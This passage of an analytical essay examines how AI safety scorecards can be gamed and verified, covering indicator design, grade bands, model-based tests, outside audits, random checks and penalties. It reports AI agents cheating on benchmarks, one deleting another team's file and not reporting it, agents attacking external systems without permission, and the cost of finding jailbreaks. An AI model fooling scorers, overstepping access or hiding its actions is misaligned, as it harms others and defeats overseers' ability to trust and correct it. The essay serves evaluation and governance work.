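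Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, studied when uncertainty about how work will be rewarded helps. Applied to AI, their model might involve a rater that wants developers to work on both testing and security. Some developers find testing easier and others find security easier, but the rater can't tell which. If it publishes fixed weights, it cannot get both kinds of developer to do both tasks. It could instead announce that a coin toss will decide which task counts more. A cautious developer would then do some of each to avoid depending on the toss.

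Hiding the weights works only if the developer knows more than the rater about its own costs, dislikes risk enough to hedge, and serves the rater better by balancing the two tasks. Ederer and colleagues prove that if any one of these conditions fails, the rater can do at least as well with published weights. Ball similarly finds that adding randomness to a linear score does not make it more accurate. Their conclusions differ partly because Ball's rater wants accurate scores, while the rater in Ederer and colleagues' model wants balanced effort.

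Uncertainty may also lead developers that dislike risk to refuse to take part. An employer has to pay workers more if their wages depend partly on chance, but a rater doesn't pay developers, so it can't compensate them for the risk this way. The transparency index already struggles to get companies to submit reports.

With few companies, luck could also decide the ranking. Suppose the transparency index secretly drew 25 of its 100 indicators each year. A company that met 46 of the 100, as Anthropic did, would still average 46% across draws, but the standard deviation from the draw alone would be about nine points. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI scored between 35 and 46, so a different draw could easily reorder them. Scoring every company on the same indicators would cancel only some of the luck. Random selection is more useful for deciding which claims to audit, because the rater can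 still score every indicator.

Developers rated by the AI Safety Index face a milder kind of uncertainty, because they do not know how reviewers weigh its indicators. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that secrecy rarely lasts, because people can learn the rules by watching the results, and that it favours insiders. AI developers and raters form a small field in which people change jobs and advise one another, so some companies would probably learn hidden criteria before others. The exact test questions are the safest things to keep secret. A developer that knows the rater will test resistance to harmful requests can still prepare by making its model more resistant.

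### Stable or changing indicators

New indicators make old ways of gaming the ratings less useful, but readers can no longer tell whether a higher score means a company has improved. The transparency index had this problem when it replaced or revised most of its indicators in 2025.

Frequent changes to a scorecard's indicators can favour presentation over real work. Suppose each indicator has a 50% chance of surviving from one edition to the next. A developer can write a document this month and get credit in the current edition. If better security takes two more editions to build, the indicator for it has only a 25% chance of still being there, so a developer that cares about its score would write the document.

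In Frankel and Kartik's analysis, a rater does better by committing to a lower weight in advance than by adjusting the weights after each edition. The AI Safety Index's reviewers could also be tempted to readjust, although they use judgement instead of a formula. If companies' documents became more honest because reviewers had learned to discount them, reviewers might start trusting them again.

A rater could keep the same indicators for work that takes years, such as security and independent oversight, and frequently replace the tests that developers can train for. It could also score the previous edition's evidence on any new indicators. If the Future of Life Institute had done this for Current Harms, readers could better tell whether Meta's lower grade in that area came from its conduct or from the new indicators.

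The small number of companies helps here, because rescoring nine of them takes fairly little work. But with so few companies, a rater cannot use statistics to separate the effect of a new indicator from everything else that changed that year. If a company releases a new model, loses its safety team and faces new questions between two editions, the rater has only one change in score from which to judge the effects of all three.

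### Precise ranks or broad bands

Exact ranks influence readers, as they influenced American college applicants, but they also reward companies for tiny gains. In the AI Safety Index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud could swap places if one reviewer gave one slightly different grade.

If the institute dropped the pluses and minuses from its published grades, it would discourage small real improvements as much as small cosmetic ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would get a C, Meta a D and the other five companies an F. Z.ai would have no reason to polish its documents to stay ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Better disclosure alone would probably no longer lift xAI out of the failing grades, but neither would raising its Current Harms grade from an F to a C.

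Grade bands would give most companies less reason to game their ratings, but companies near a boundary would have more. Google DeepMind's 2.01, for example, is just above the minimum of 2.0 for a C. A slightly lower grade from one reviewer could have put it in the same band as Meta, which scored 1.32.

The institute could place the boundaries at large gaps between scores, such as the one between Google DeepMind and Meta. But it would have to choose the boundaries after seeing the scores, which would let it decide which companies to group together. The groups would also no longer match its written standards, and a company could change groups because its competitors' scores had changed.

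Bands may encourage companies to take part. Frankel and Kartik mention research by Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen on combining test results into broader categories to increase voluntary participation. A developer that expects to come eighth of nine might be more willing to answer a survey if it would appear in a group of five. The institute would have to stop publishing scores to two decimal places, because any journalist could sort them and print the ranking. A less drastic option is to publish each score with a range that shows how much the reviewers disagreed. Readers could then see that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are effectively tied, and the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind would still be visible.

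## Tests, audits and penalties

A rater learns nothing new about a developer by changing its scorecard's weights and grade bands. To find out whether Birch really holds drills, or whether Grok refuses dangerous requests, the rater needs evidence that the developer did not write. It can get some by testing released models, and more if the developer opens its private records to auditors.

### Ratings based on model tests

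FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. It ranks models by their safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a reusable way past each model's safeguards. A method counted as reusable if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking.

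Finding an attack method that worked in every field cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. Attacking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no reusable method against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the $58 for Grok. It warns that this does not prove that either model is secure, since a skilled attacker might do better than its tools. The low scores are hard to excuse because every weakness FAR.AI found has a known defence that other developers already use.

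The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. Its most widely reported benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent cheats if it fools the scoring system or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

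OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a single scenario can add at most 4 percentage points. One scenario could therefore explain Anthropic's 3.3-point gap behind OpenAI, but not Grok's 50.1-point gap.

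Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The figure is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model from November 2026. Both look low, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

GPT-6.2 Astra: 1 - 0.986²⁰ = 25%

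Gemini 4 Neon: 1 - 0.943²⁰ = 69%

Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may notice and block someone who keeps trying, so these figures only illustrate how a small gap can grow.

A model could get a perfect score for refusing harmful requests by refusing everything. To account for this, the Safety Index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) also counts how often a model answers harmless requests. If refusing harmful requests counted for two-thirds of the score and answering harmless ones for one-third, a model that refused everything would score 67, while one that handled 90% of both kinds correctly would score 90. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

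Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but it runs models with downloadable weights itself, without safety filters. Its scores may therefore understate how safe these models are when a business adds filters. Mistral made a similar complaint about the AI Safety Index.

### Where tests and documents disagree

Four developers appear in both of the main document-based safety scorecards and in the results from FAR.AI and Gray Swan:

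| Developer | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI | Cost to get past safeguards | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | Over $14,000 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | Over $14,000 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | 2.01 | 20% | Under $300 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | $58 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the top two in every column. This suggests that companies with better documents also tend to have better-behaved models, but four companies are too few to show it. Even if document quality and test results were unrelated, the same two of the four developers would rank highest on both one time in six.

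Google's position is less clear. The Future of Life Institute put it just behind OpenAI and far ahead of xAI, but FAR.AI found Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards only somewhat harder to get past than Grok's. SaferAI's scores, like FAR.AI's test, put Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of Google and xAI. That agreement may be a coincidence, because SaferAI marked Google down for vague wording, which does not make a model easier to misuse.

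Results also differ among Google's models, with Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. A customer who chose Google for its company grade would therefore learn little about the model it was buying. To turn test results into a company score, a rater has to decide which models count. If the rater tests only the flagship, a developer can neglect its cheaper models, which may have more users.

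### What tests of released models miss

A test of a released model cannot show how a company uses models it has not released. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal test that no rater could have bought access to. Raters also cannot learn from a chatbot's answers whether thieves could steal the model's weights or whether executives can overrule the safety team.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that judging a company by its models alone leads to wrong conclusions, because risk also depends on its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A developer that knows a test's questions can prepare a model for them, so Gray Swan keeps its questions private.

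### Audits with access to private information

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits in which outside experts check a developer's safety claims against information the public cannot see. Depending on the audit, they might examine a model's internal workings, read governance records, review how the company divides its computing power and interview staff. An auditor with this access could ask Birch for the log of its last drill and find that none exists. It could also confirm Alder's forty-minute drill without publishing details that would help an attacker.

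Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore describe four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and can mainly judge a particular AI system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
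| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even a company that reached the near-term goal could still be hiding something serious from its auditor. A scorecard that gave one point for "has an outside audit" would score a brief review based on the company's own account the same as a far deeper investigation. Publishing the level and date of each audit would be more useful. Because AI systems change so quickly, Brundage and colleagues want a finding to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, which could happen within days.

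A company that pays for its own audit can also look for a lenient auditor. Suppose a company deserves to fail, but each auditor has a 30% chance of passing it by mistake. If it can quietly hire three and publish only the best result, its chance of getting at least one pass is

1 - 0.7³ = 66%

To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund while an independent body assigns the auditors.

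Other safeguards are meant to make the audit harder to game. Auditors would choose their own measures rather than confirm results on ones the company picked, and could widen an audit if they found a problem. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A nonprofit body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as an American board supervises the accountants who audit listed companies.

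Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations could gain work or influence if audits became common. Other authors come from universities and policy institutes that would gain less.

### The White House timetable

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.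 The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By January 31, 2027, they will have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review their compliance with the accord. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

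The minimum standards cover the companies' controls, not the auditors. They are also due a month after the companies hire the auditors, so the auditors may start work before anyone has agreed what they should check against. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or limit the audit to minor risks, and still keep its promise. Desai's criticism is sound, although she runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules.

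If the companies meet the first deadline, all six will have an outside auditor. They will then score the same on any indicator based only on having one, whatever their auditors do. A rater would learn more by asking what the auditor was allowed to see, what it found and what the company changed as a result. Since the auditors report to the companies' boards, the public may hear only what the companies choose to publish.

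### Random checks and unverified claims

A rater that cannot arrange full audits could still check a few claims at random. Suppose a developer makes 40 claims about its practices and four of them are false. A rater that checks five claims has a 43% chance of finding a false one, and a rater that checks ten has a 70% chance. The developer has to be ready to prove every claim, because it cannot tell which ones the rater will choose.

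Random checks also need a penalty. With five checks among 40 claims, each false claim has a one-in-eight chance of detection. If a false claim earns one point when nobody checks it and costs P points when somebody does, the developer can expect to gain

(7/8 × 1) - (1/8 × P)

Lying pays unless P is more than seven points. A rater that merely took back the one point would hardly discourage anyone.

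CMS could require nursing homes to submit payroll records. An AI rater cannot force a company to prove its claims, but it can show unverified claims separately. Birch's score for incident response would read "four claimed, none verified". If Alder published its procedures and let someone inspect its logs, its score would read "four claimed, four verified". Google's whistleblowing score, which is based on survey answers, would be labelled in a similar way. Separate figures would also give companies a reason to invite inspectors, since written claims alone would not earn a verified point.

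Verification costs money, and a small developer may have nobody free to guide an inspector through its records. Raters could reduce this disadvantage by paying for the checks and asking each company for the same small number of them.

### Penalties for broken promises

Raters usually give credit when a company makes a promise, so they should take away more than that credit if the company breaks it. Suppose a promise earns one point, a broken promise that outsiders notice costs three, and outsiders notice half of all broken promises. A company with a 10% chance of breaking its promise can expect

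1 - (0.1 × 0.5 × 3) = 0.85 points

A company with an 80% chance of breaking it can expect

1 - (0.8 × 0.5 × 3) = -0.2 points

Only the first company still has a reason to make the promise, so readers can learn more about a company from its promise. A larger penalty would deter more companies from promising insincerely, but it would also deter honest companies that worry about missing a deadline, as the fines under California's SB 53 may do.

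The rater would also have to keep a record of promises that companies withdraw. Otherwise, a company could get credit for a promise for years and delete it shortly before it had to act. A company should be able to change its mind when it learns something new, but it should lose the credit immediately, and the rater could deduct more if the company gave no notice or reason. A penalty that lasted for several editions of the scorecard would also stop a company from offsetting a broken promise by making a new one.

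### Conflicts of interest among raters

Raters ask companies to disclose conflicts of interest, but some raters have conflicts too. SaferAI rated a framework that it had helped G42 write. FAR.AI ranks the safeguards of frontier models and has helped frontier developers improve theirs. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, helped Artificial Analysis draw up the list of risks behind its Safety Index. Gray Swan supported that list and sorts its own general risks into nearly the same five categories, so the two ratings are less independent of each other than they look. These ties don't show that any result is biased, and raters would know less about AI if they never worked with developers.

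Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows how specific a disclosure can be. The nonprofit, which evaluates AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It received nothing directly from developers and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. Transluce promises to disclose any paid evaluation and to require the developer to do the same. Its policy follows AEF-1, a standard that requires outside evaluators to publish and apply a policy on conflicts of interest.

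Readers can use these figures but cannot tell how much to adjust a score for them. Anthropic employees who own shares in the company would gain if its reputation for safety improved, even if they never mentioned it to Transluce. A rater can reduce the problem by keeping anyone with a tie to a company from scoring it. If that would leave too few experts, the rater could publish the score with and without that person's grade. On a panel of seven, a reviewer who grades a company one letter above the others raises its average by 1/7, or 0.14 points. That is enough to reorder some companies in the AI Safety Index, but not to lift xAI past Meta. Publishing both averages would also reveal that reviewer's grade, which the Future of Life Institute currently keeps confidential.

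### Admitted faults and silence

Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, according to Mascellino. A scorecard that deducted a point for each reported incident would rank Anthropic below a company that had never searched its own records. Companies would soon report fewer incidents or stop looking for them.

Suppose a developer finds a fault that nobody else knows about. A rater gives three points out of ten for an admitted fault, five for saying nothing and zero if someone exposes a fault that the company hid. If the developer thinks it has a 25% chance of being found out, silence is worth

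0.75 × 5 = 3.75 points

The developer would therefore hide the fault. If the rater instead gave five points for an admitted fault and two for silence, silence would be worth 1.5 points and the developer would do better to admit the fault.

If a rater gives an average score to developers that disclose nothing, those with poor records have a reason to stay silent. Suppose four developers deserve eight, six, four and two points for how they handle incidents, but only they know it. If the rater gives silent developers the average of five, the two worst disclose nothing, although they deserve an average of only three. If the rater then lowers the score for silence to three, the developer that deserves four has a reason to publish its record, and only the worst one stays silent. A rater should therefore score silence close to the worst record it considers plausible.

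This works only if companies can prove what they say and have no good reason to keep it private. But a description of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief, and a company facing a lawsuit may not want to publish evidence against itself. Companies with such reasons could show their records to an auditor, who would confirm the score without publishing the details. The rater should also record whether a company refused to answer, said the question did not apply or was never asked.

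A company that reports no incidents should have to show how it looked for them. OpenAI, for instance, could honestly have reported no incidents until Hugging Face told it about the attack. Asking how a company monitors its agents, and how often the monitoring catches a planted fault, would distinguish a careful company with no incidents from one that never checks.

If raters are too lenient towards companies that confess, a developer might report a stream of trivial faults to look candid, or expect a good grade after a disaster because it was honest about it. Raters can avoid this by scoring harm and reporting separately, so that an admission improves only the reporting score. They could also set a time limit for admissions, as CMS does for nursing homes that admit miscoding, to give companies a reason to check their own records before an auditor arrives.
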